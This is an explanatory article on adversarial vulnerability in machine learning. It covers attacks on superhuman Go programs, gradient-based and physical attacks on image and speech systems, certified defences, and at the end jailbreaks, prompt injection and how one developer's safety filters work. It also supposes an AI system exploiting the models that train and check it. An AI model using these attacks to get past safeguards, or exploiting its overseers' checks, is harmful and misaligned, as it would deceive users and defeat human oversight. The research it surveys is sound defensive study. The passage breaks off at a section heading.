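# Adversarial vulnerability in machine learning and whether superhuman systems will share it

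## The argument and its terms

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of such a system to fail on inputs chosen to make it fail, despite doing well on ordinary ones. Researchers have found it in image classifiers, speech recognisers, robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models. Whether it will persist in systems that outperform the best humans is an open question, and the answer matters for how much harm those systems could do.

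In the board game Go, researchers have attacked a system that was already stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did so by steering play towards an unusual arrangement of stones that KataGo misjudged, and that a person with a few months' experience might have handled. The program is otherwise bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and in a month on a public Go server it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Researchers call such a program an adversarial policy, meaning an agent trained to beat one particular opponent, the victim, rather than to be good at the task in general.

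### Terms

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone chooses in order to make a system fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it slightly more narrowly, as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. "Modified" fits a photograph with altered pixels better than it fits a run of Go moves, since the adversary in Go only placed stones under the same rules as any player. "Chosen" covers both, as well as an untouched photograph that an attacker found by searching for one the classifier gets wrong.

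Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs an attacker would pick. For a classifier $f$, let $x$ be an input from the ordinary distribution $D$, $y$ its correct label, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the answer gets worse. The average-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,].$$

Now let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs that the attacker may put in place of $x$ without changing the correct answer. The worst-case loss is

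$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Since $A(x)$ contains $x$, the second quantity is never smaller than the first, and it can be much larger. Finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible for a large network and a rich set $A(x)$. An attack finds some bad $x'$, which gives a lower bound on the maximum. A successful attack therefore shows that a system is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe, because a better attack may exist.

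Ordinary testing does little to reveal the gap, because developers train and test these systems on specific cases. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) notes that this reveals little about how they handle other cases. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who has broken many published defences, gives a reason to study the worst case even where nobody is attacking. He argues in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that if a determined adversary cannot cause a failure, chance will not cause it either. But a search can still find a failure that chance has not caused. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness, because the arrangement of stones behind it is very rare in normal play.

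A threat model is a description of what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and how much computing the attacker can use. The Go adversary could only place stones or pass. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights, the numbers set during training. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The limit on computing matters because, without it, somebody could "attack" KataGo by training a better Go player. The limit on what the attacker may change matters as much. Wang and colleagues set aside an attack by other researchers that adds two chosen moves to the board, arguing that an attacker able to dictate the opponent's moves could simply make it resign. Robustness is good worst-case performance against a stated threat model, so a claim of robustness has no definite meaning without one.

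Attackers also differ in how much of the system they can see. Those with white-box access have the weights and can calculate how each small change to the input would change the output. Those with grey-box access lack the weights but can run parts of the model freely, as in the Go attack. Those with black-box access see only final outputs, like an ordinary customer of a hosted model. Vassilev and colleagues define these categories by knowledge of the training data and the model's design as well as the weights, and treat grey-box access as a range. They argue that white-box attacks, though they assume a great deal, are worth studying because they test a system against the worst attacker it could meet. Their white-box category includes adaptive attacks, which are tuned against the particular defence they face.

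Transfer occurs when an attack found against one system works against another. Because of transfer, keeping a model's weights secret protects it less, since an attacker can develop the attack on a model with public weights and then use it against a closed one. The Go attack transferred weakly when the adversary itself played other programs, but it worked much better against them when a human expert learned the method from the adversary's game records.

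### Failures of other kinds

If a self-driving car drives through a stop sign because somebody has put stickers on it so that the car's classifier classifies it as a speed limit sign, the failure is adversarial. Vassilev and colleagues include stop signs misclassified in this way among the well-known demonstrations.

The same car might miss a clean sign in thick fog. This is ordinary error, because nobody chose the fog. It adds to the average error rate in proportion to how common fog is, and more foggy training images would probably reduce it. Vassilev and colleagues place this sort of inaccuracy outside their subject. But if someone who wants a crash waits for a foggy night and sends the car out then, the fog becomes a chosen input, and what matters is how many nights the attacker has to choose from.

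If the car's training data had instead contained no stop signs of the local design, the car would lack a skill. It would fail at every local sign, with or without stickers, and nobody would have to search for the failure. In a game, a missing skill is harder to tell from an adversarial weakness, because any loss might mean that the opponent is better overall. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for non-transitivity, a circle of results like the one in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. A generally stronger player would have beaten the amateurs too, so the circle is good evidence that the adversary exploits something specific to KataGo.

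The car's software might also identify the sign correctly and drive on, because its training rewarded short journeys more than it penalised running stop signs. This is misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its designers wanted. It is a separate problem from adversarial vulnerability, since the stickers could still fool a car with exactly the right objective. Each problem can contribute to the other, though. For example, when developers train one system on scores from another, the first is rewarded for outputs that fool the scorer, so a vulnerability in the scorer can cause misalignment in the system being trained.

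### The argument

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023) is the fullest statement of the argument. Its lead writer, Adam Gleave, was also a lead author of the Go paper and founded FAR AI, a nonprofit for AI safety research. The essay is also FAR AI's research agenda, so Gleave was arguing for a programme of work as well as a forecast. He disputed an assumption he found common among safety researchers, that systems would become robust on their own as they grew more capable and more general. The assumption is plausible because a classifier that falls for a doctored photograph has presumably learned poor features, while a system that matches humans might have learned features at least as good as ours and should then be no easier to fool than we are.

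With one premise (the fourth) that leans on later measurements, the argument runs:

1. A moderately resourced attacker can exploit every current machine-learning system that performs a non-trivial task.
2. This has stayed true through large gains in skill and much work on defence.
3. Superhuman skill in a domain does not remove the vulnerability.
4. Measurements of how attack and defence scale do not show the vulnerability ending before general superhuman systems exist.
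5. So such systems will probably be exploitable when developers first build them.
6. That can contribute to catastrophe.

Gleave calls premise 1 a "best guess". The qualifier "non-trivial" excludes games like tic-tac-toe, where the minimax algorithm can search every line of play to its end and so produce an agent that nobody can exploit. The qualifier "moderately resourced" distinguishes machine-learning systems from ordinary software. Major operating systems almost certainly contain serious holes too, but most attackers cannot find one, whereas Gleave describes exploiting machine-learning systems as "often alarmingly easy".

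Carlini counts over nine thousand papers in ten years on adversarial examples for image classifiers, but sees "very limited progress." He allows that researchers may have chosen too hard a version of the problem, in which the attacker has the entire model and may alter any pixel. The lack of progress is therefore limited evidence about weaker and more realistic attackers.

Most of the support for premise 3 comes from Go. Gleave's group chose the game because they expected it to be difficult to attack. Go has one winner and one loser, so programs are designed entirely to withstand an opponent. KataGo also searches ahead before each move, which should catch some of the network's mistakes. If an attack succeeds even in Go, systems that are easier to attack should be vulnerable too. However, Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and evidence from a single game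 cannot rule this out.

The premise about scaling had little evidence behind it in 2023, when Gleave knew of no quantitative scaling laws for robustness, meaning formulas that relate it to a model's size or training. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Exploitable by Default*, he reported measurements showing that bigger models were more robust, but that robustness improved much more slowly than capability, so superhuman models "could still be very subhuman in terms of robustness". The premise requires only that no measured trend points to the problem ending in time.

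Step 5 is probabilistic, and Gleave gave numbers for a version of it. He put a 20% chance on somebody solving robustness before the arrival of "transformative AI", on which a large fraction of world output would come to depend. Transformative AI is not quite the same as general superhuman AI, but a forecast about one is evidence about the other.

He thinks adversarial vulnerability could lead to catastrophe indirectly, not that an attack on an AI system would itself be the disaster. His main worry is that an AI system will exploit the other AI systems that its developers use to train and check it, and end up misaligned. His secondary worry is that a well-meaning system may be unable to hold bad actors in check if others can trick it.

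### What would count as solving it

Gleave sets a low bar, counting robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. He would tolerate bounded losses, such as those from attackers who can permanently trick AI systems into handing over 10% more resources in a trade. He would even accept attackers who can divert most of a system's resources for a while, provided they cause no permanent harm and eventually run out of such tricks.

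His toy example is again a car. A reward model, a learned scorer that supplies the training signal, gives the car +1 for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing. Because of a flaw, it also gives +3 for circling the block when a certain sequence of stickers appears on road signs. Anyone with the stickers can send the car round in circles, so it is vulnerable, but the worst outcome is that the passenger arrives late. If all flaws were like this one, the problem would count as solved under Gleave's definition.

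This makes the argument harder to establish than it first appears. Most of the evidence for the first three premises consists of misread images, lost games and similar failures, which the definition allows. A critic could accept all of these results and still deny that advanced systems will be exploitable in the sense that matters. The critic would have to argue that developers can protect the few high-stakes decisions even if the many small ones remain open to attack, and Gleave himself grants that guarantees against catastrophic mistakes alone might be enough. An argument for catastrophe therefore also has to show that familiar kinds of attack will work where the stakes are highest and the defenders most careful.

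### An inductive argument and its possible defeaters

No theorem shows that every learned system must be exploitable in practice. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, because optimal play in a game as complex as Go is intractable. This shows that weak spots exist, but not that an attacker with a realistic budget can find them. No theorem guarantees safety either. Vassilev and colleagues note that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms with formal proofs of security under stated conditions, whereas widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs. The argument that superhuman systems will be vulnerable therefore rests on the record of past systems and a judgement that future ones will resemble them.

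Cryptography also shows how an induction of this kind can go wrong. As Gleave recounts, for many decades no cipher could withstand serious codebreaking, and in the Second World War both sides read many of each other's messages. Anyone extrapolating from that record would have expected the next cipher to be broken too. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has survived heavy scrutiny, and cryptographers still believe it is secure in practice. A comparable invention in machine learning would end the run of failures there, and it would have been hard to predict from those failures.

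Less dramatic evidence could also count against the argument. If a system for a hard task held out against well-funded attackers who knew its defences, premise 1 would be false. Gleave sorts defences into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet tried hard to break. Without a limit, that sorting would allow any successful defence to be dismissed as untested, so the premise stays testable only if both sides agree beforehand how much effort makes a serious attempt. Premise 4 would be undercut by a measured trend in which the resources needed for attack grow faster than those needed for defence. If superhuman programs in other games resisted the same methods, that would suggest that premise 3 is true of Go, or of one way of training Go programs, rather than of superhuman skill in general. Gleave proposed chess as a next test and expected chess programs to be harder to attack.

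The most serious doubt is about which past systems are a fair guide to future ones. Gleave's evidence in 2023 came from Go programs, which were superhuman but narrow, and from language models, which were general but below human level at many tasks. He had no example of a system that was both superhuman and general, and he thinks the most hopeful possibility is that such a system would be robust in a way that systems with only one of these properties are not. A related view is that adversarial failures are a symptom of incompetence, because current systems offer only a "facsimile of intelligence", and that the failures will go away once systems are truly intelligent. Gleave finds this plausible, and expects it to persuade mainly people who think transformative AI is decades off. If this view is right, systems should become steadily harder to exploit as they get better at the same task, which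 researchers can test.

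## Image classifiers and speech recognisers under attack

Researchers have attacked image classifiers for longer than most other learned systems, so these attacks are a long-running test of premises 1 and 2. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that they could make a network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels by amounts too small to see. The method worked on every network and image they tried.

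### How an attack on an image works

A computer stores each pixel as three colour values, each at one of 256 levels. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so that one level is 1/255. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),y).$$

This is the worst-case loss from before, with $A(x)$ now the set of all images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, called a norm ball. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any colour value, so $\varepsilon=8/255$ lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. Researchers keep $\varepsilon$ small so that the picture looks the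 same and the correct label does not change.

An attacker with white-box access can use the same calculus that trains the network. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each colour value and adjusts the image to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step:

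$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

Every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The iterated form takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big).$$

The clip operation keeps every value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Attacks commonly use twenty steps of $0.15\,\varepsilon$ each. The iterated attack is stronger because the network's response is nonlinear, so the gradient at the original image soon stops pointing in the best direction.

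A linear classifier shows how such small changes can add up. Suppose that it scores an image as $s(x)=w\cdot x$, with one weight per colour value, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the score. A typical input from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. Let the weights have an average size of 0.001. With $\varepsilon=4/255$, the best attack moves each value against the sign of its weight and shifts the score by

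$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\frac{4}{255}\times150{,}528\times0.001\approx2.4,$$

though no pixel visibly changes. If the score is the log-odds of the label, this takes the classifier from 90% confidence to about 46%, and the label flips. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its pushes mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.001 and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the score typically moves by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against an attacker. Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far this account carries over to them.

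### Robust accuracy from 2013 to the current leaders

Early papers each measured robustness with their own attacks, so their figures are hard to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, applies the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, to every model. Its standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, allows $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. An ordinary network with no defence labels 94.78% of the clean pictures correctly and 0.00% of the attacked ones.

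Nearly all the progress since then has come from adversarial training. For each batch of images, the developer runs an iterated attack against the current network, then updates the weights using the attacked images instead of the originals. Aleksander Madry and colleagues put the method into its standard form in 2017. It requires a lot of computation because each weight update must be preceded by several rounds of attack.

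The table shows robust accuracy since then. The current leaders' figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended models with undefended ones. For ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the 2022 figures come from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), and the 2020 figures come from a later test on 1,000 images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The last column gives the attack success rate, the share of correct answers that the attack overturns.

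| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.00% | 100% |
| | Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49% |
| | Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 28% |
| | Current leader, from 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | A 2020 model | 70.5% | 40.0% | 43% |
| | A 2022 model | 75.05% | 47.42% | 37% |
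| | Current leader, from 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |

This is progress, since an attack that once always succeeded now fails about four times in five against the best models. But it has been slow. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 22 points from the 2017 model to the late-2020 leader, and by only 9 more by 2024. When Bunzel checked in July 2026, the leaderboard's newest model still dated from 2024. That could mean the method is near its limit, or only that researchers have moved on to other problems. The best ImageNet model's accuracy under attack is about the same as the accuracy on clean images achieved in 2012 by AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom.

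Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has similar tiny pictures but 100 classes, the leading model classifies 75.13% of clean pictures correctly and 44.78% of attacked ones, so attacks still overturn about two in five correct answers. Models of the same sort score much higher against a weaker attacker. When the attacker is limited to $\ell_2$ changes of length 0.5, the leading CIFAR-10 model keeps 87.28% robust accuracy. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 is a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times as long.

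These defended models are also less accurate on clean images. The CIFAR-10 leader's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison, and the ImageNet leader's is 12.2 points below. Some of that gap exists because the best undefended models use stronger designs and often more data. Compared with undefended networks of the same or similar design, defended models are on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of Bunzel's matches are approximate, though all the ImageNet ones are direct. The gap has been narrowing. Defended ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, while the best undefended accuracy rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%.

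All these robust accuracies are upper limits. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports each model's accuracy under both a 100-step iterated attack and AutoAttack. One 2024 network keeps 48.4% accuracy under the first and 42.4% under the second, so using only the first attack would have overstated its robustness by six points.

### Defences that adaptive attacks broke

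A six-point error is small for this field. The late-2020 RobustBench leaderboard includes four proposed defences with clean accuracy of about 89% to 94% but robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%. Two of them had passed peer review at major conferences.

When a defence seems to work but is later broken, the usual cause is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that cause errors. For example, a defence might round every colour value before classifying the image. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and an iterated attack stalls at the original image. An adaptive attacker gets past this by calculating the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

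*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. It found masking in seven, and broke six of those completely and one partly. Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all thirteen published defences it examined, most of which had come with such tests.

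Researchers have continued to break new defences. In August 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, which shows the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The defence had promising results against standard attacks, and the changes those attacks made to images looked to people like the wrong class, which suggested that the network had learned human-like features. About three months later Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) showed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions were masking the gradient. Their adaptive attack cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

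This record supports premise 2, but adversarial training does not fit Gleave's division of defences into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has seriously tried to break. Madry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model in 2017, and three years of better attacks lowered that figure by less than two percentage points. The claim held up even though many capable people tried to break it, but it was modest, since the model still failed on more than half of the attacked images.

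### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated distance can change the answer. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on the cost of such proofs, notes that the guarantee holds for any change within that distance, whatever its source, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The method that has worked best on large networks is randomized smoothing. It turns a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that holds a vote. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label:

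$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big(f(x+\delta)=c\big).$$

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the winning label has probability $p_A>1/2$ under the noise, no change of $\ell_2$ length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, for example, $R$ is about 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so the vote can shift only by a limited amount, however cleverly the attacker chose the change.

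Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network. The defender estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The sampling takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image.

Larger radii need more noise, and noisy images are harder to classify. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reduced this problem by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, before classifying it. It used existing models without further training and certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, up from the previous best of 57.0%. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 77.8%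 by cleaning each noisy copy 40 times with different random seeds and taking a majority vote over the results. Its certified accuracy falls to 54.6% at radius 1.5 and 25.8% at radius 3.0. Its clean accuracy also falls, from 84.0% in the version for the smallest radius to 67.8% in the version for the largest.

Gleave's 2023 essay cites DensePure as an example of the best defences but mistakenly divides its radii by 255, giving them as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255. The table that Xiao and colleagues published lists them as 0.5 and 1.5, following the set-up of Carlini and colleagues, in which colour values already run from 0 to 1. The smallest possible change to a stored image moves one colour value by one level and has length 1/255, so a guarantee out to 0.5/255 would not cover any change. The real guarantee is 255 times larger, and at radius 0.5 it covers moving a single colour value across almost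 half its range.

The correction makes the defence look better than it does in the essay, but Gleave's point mostly holds. A change of length 1.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, moves each value by about one level, which nobody would see. The largest radius that Xiao and colleagues report, 3.0, corresponds to about two levels per value. The standard leaderboard attack moves each value by up to four levels, so their certificates do not cover it.

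A second family of certified defences uses no randomness. If a network's output can never change by more than $K$ times the change in its input, where $K$ is called a Lipschitz constant, then an input with score $f(x)$ is safe from any change smaller than $|f(x)|/K$. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid $K$ for the whole network, but it is often so large that the safe distance is too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations of the data. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had at most 32 million parameters and did badly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained networks with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1.

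These results complicate premise 1. On most ImageNet images, no attacker, however skilled, can alter a smoothed classifier's label with a change of length below 0.5, except in the rare cases where the statistical estimate was wrong. The premise still holds because real attackers can make larger changes. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if it was wrong to begin with.

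### Attacks outside the norm ball

Some researchers object that norm-bounded attacks are unrealistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that few real attackers need their changes to be invisible. Someone who wants a car to ignore a stop sign could knock the sign over. Someone uploading a forbidden image can crop it, rotate it or draw on it, as long as other people can still tell what it shows. A person putting stickers on a road sign also lacks the full access that the standard test gives the attacker.

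The objection is right that the leaderboard figures do not measure real-world risk. Whether they overstate or understate it depends on the attacker. Someone who can upload any file can make every change in the norm ball and many others, so if they also have the weights, 62% robust accuracy on ImageNet is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against them. Someone who has to print an object and wait for a camera to pass has much less control, so the figures may overstate the danger they pose.

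Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, fooled classifiers simply by rotating and shifting pictures. There are so few possible rotations and shifts that an attacker can try them all without using gradients. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave little protection, and training against one kind of attack can weaken a model against another. A patch attack changes a limited number of pixels by any amount. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a round sticker that, when placed beside another object, made classifiers label the picture as a toaster. The same sticker worked in many scenes, so the attacker did not need to know in advance what the camera would see.

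A physical object has to fool the classifier from different angles and in different light. Attackers average the gradient over many simulated views so that the design works on most of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a standard ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2018). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). Their classifier misread it as the sign they had chosen in 84.8% of the frames, but they had trained that classifier themselves and knew its weights. A commercial car also uses maps and more than one frame, so these results do not show how often it would drive through a stop sign altered this way.

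Other parts of a system can make up for a classifier's mistakes. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges that robustness is most likely to come from defences of this kind, including redundant components and human oversight. These would lower the risk from road signs without making classifiers harder to fool.

Classifiers have improved most on unmodified photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presented a collection of ordinary photographs that a standard network got wrong. Another network of the period labelled only about 2% correctly. By 2022 CoCa, a much larger model trained on images and captions, scored about 90%. This supports the view that some adversarial failures result from incompetence and disappear as systems improve. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose those photographs to defeat an older network. An attacker would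 search for photographs that CoCa gets wrong, and a high score on the old collection doesn't show how hard they would be to find.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Because these models can describe a scene, read a sign and count objects, they are better than older classifiers for testing whether broader skill brings robustness.

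Commercial models of early 2025 remained vulnerable to small pixel changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 without access to their weights. They used several public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content, and altered a picture until random crops of it had nearly the same encoding as crops of a quite different target picture. When the commercial models described the altered pictures, more than 90% of the descriptions matched the target closely enough to count as a success. The attack allowed $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 16/255, which is four times the usual ImageNet limit and can be faintly visible.

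Attacks do not always transfer this easily between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make models comply with harmful requests. Across more than 40 models with public weights, the images worked on the models used to optimise them but almost never on others. Attacks that make a model misidentify what is in a picture may transfer better because many models encode images similarly, while their training to refuse harmful requests differs more. Whatever the reason, keeping a model's weights secret protects it much better against some image attacks than against others.

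*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the voting method, a certified defence, to these models. Voting requires a fixed set of options, so a defender must first sort free-text answers into classes. The guarantee covers the answer's class but not its wording.

### Speech recognisers

A speech recogniser turns a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings taken thousands of times per second, into text. Attacking one is much like attacking an image classifier, except that the attacker usually wants a particular transcript rather than just any error.

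Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked an open-source version of DeepSpeech, a neural recogniser. For each short slice of sound, DeepSpeech gives a probability for every letter. Many letter sequences produce the same text, because the system merges repeats and drops blanks, and its training loss adds up the probabilities of all of them. This loss is a smooth function of the waveform, so the attacker can follow its gradient. Given a recording $x$ and a chosen transcript $t$, Carlini and Wagner looked for a change $\delta$ that minimises

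$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(x+\delta,t),$$

while keeping $\delta$ below a set loudness. The first term keeps the change quiet and the second makes the transcript more likely, with $c$ setting the balance. Whenever they succeeded, they lowered the loudness limit and ran the search again.

The attack on the speech recogniser succeeded for every recording and target phrase tested. On average the change was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, so its peak amplitude was about one thirty-fifth of the speech's. The attack could insert up to 50 characters per second of audio, far more than anyone can say in that time, and could hide a phrase in music. But it required access to the recogniser's weights, and it worked only when the file was fed directly to the program. When the file was played through a loudspeaker, echoes and microphone noise destroyed the effect.

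Yakura and Sakuma (2018) soon overcame that limitation in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They averaged the gradient over recordings of how different rooms distort sound, much as the makers of the turtle averaged over views. Their audio could make DeepSpeech transcribe short phrases such as "hello world" when they played it in a real room. Attacks played over the air need louder changes and shorter phrases.

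OpenAI trained Whisper, which it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio, and the system copes well with accents, background noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022) found in *There Is More Than One Kind of Robustness* that it was still vulnerable to noise designed to fool it. With changes 35 to 45 decibels quieter than the speech, they could ruin Whisper's transcripts or make it produce a sentence of their choice. These changes were, on average, at least as quiet as those that had worked on DeepSpeech, though the two studies measured loudness differently. Whisper was much better than DeepSpeech at transcribing speech but not clearly harder to attack, as one would expect from premise 2.

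A later attack on Whisper worked across recordings without a new search for each one. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a 0.64-second sound that, when added to the start of a recording, made the targeted model stop at once and transcribe nothing. It worked on more than 97% of the speech samples. Someone could use such a sound to hide a recording's content from an automatic moderation system that relies on transcripts.

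Audio language models accept speech directly and reply or take actions, so an attack on one can do more than corrupt a transcript. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Alibaba's open model Qwen2-Audio. They made quiet changes to audio that caused the model to respond as if it had heard its wake phrase, or to act on a command such as changing a calendar entry. They also made background noise that worsened its answers to other people. This noise worked when played through the air, so a bystander could carry out the attack without access to the user's device. But they used the model's weights to design these sounds, so the results are weaker evidence about closed commercial assistants.

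## Language models: jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models are the most general systems that researchers can attack today, so they are the closest test of how premises 1 and 2 might hold for general superhuman systems. Most tests of image classifiers restrict the attacker to changes within a norm ball, but someone attacking a chatbot can write anything, so there is no comparable bounded set of inputs for a robustness proof to cover.

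### Who attacks and what stands in the way

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer tried to prevent through training or filters. The attacker is the user, and the people at risk are usually outsiders, such as the victims of a weapon the model helped design. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from what its user asked. The attacker is an outsider and the victim is the user, whose assistant might, for example, send private files to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attack violates, the model designer's or the user's.

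Developers can monitor and suspend the accounts of people who attempt jailbreaks, but someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page needs no account. Injected instructions are also harder to recognise than jailbreaks. A request for help making a nerve agent is dangerous whoever makes it, whereas an instruction to delete a file is ordinary if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a web page.

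Developers protect models by training them to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters, separate programs that inspect the user's message, the model's reasoning or its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model of July 2026. One set monitors the model's internal activations while it writes. If the activations match a pattern associated with harmful content, the system pauses the output while another check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model that reasons about whether an answer breaks the rules. On deliberately difficult test cases, this two-stage system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

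OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of requests. Serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would make slow and expensive progress.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

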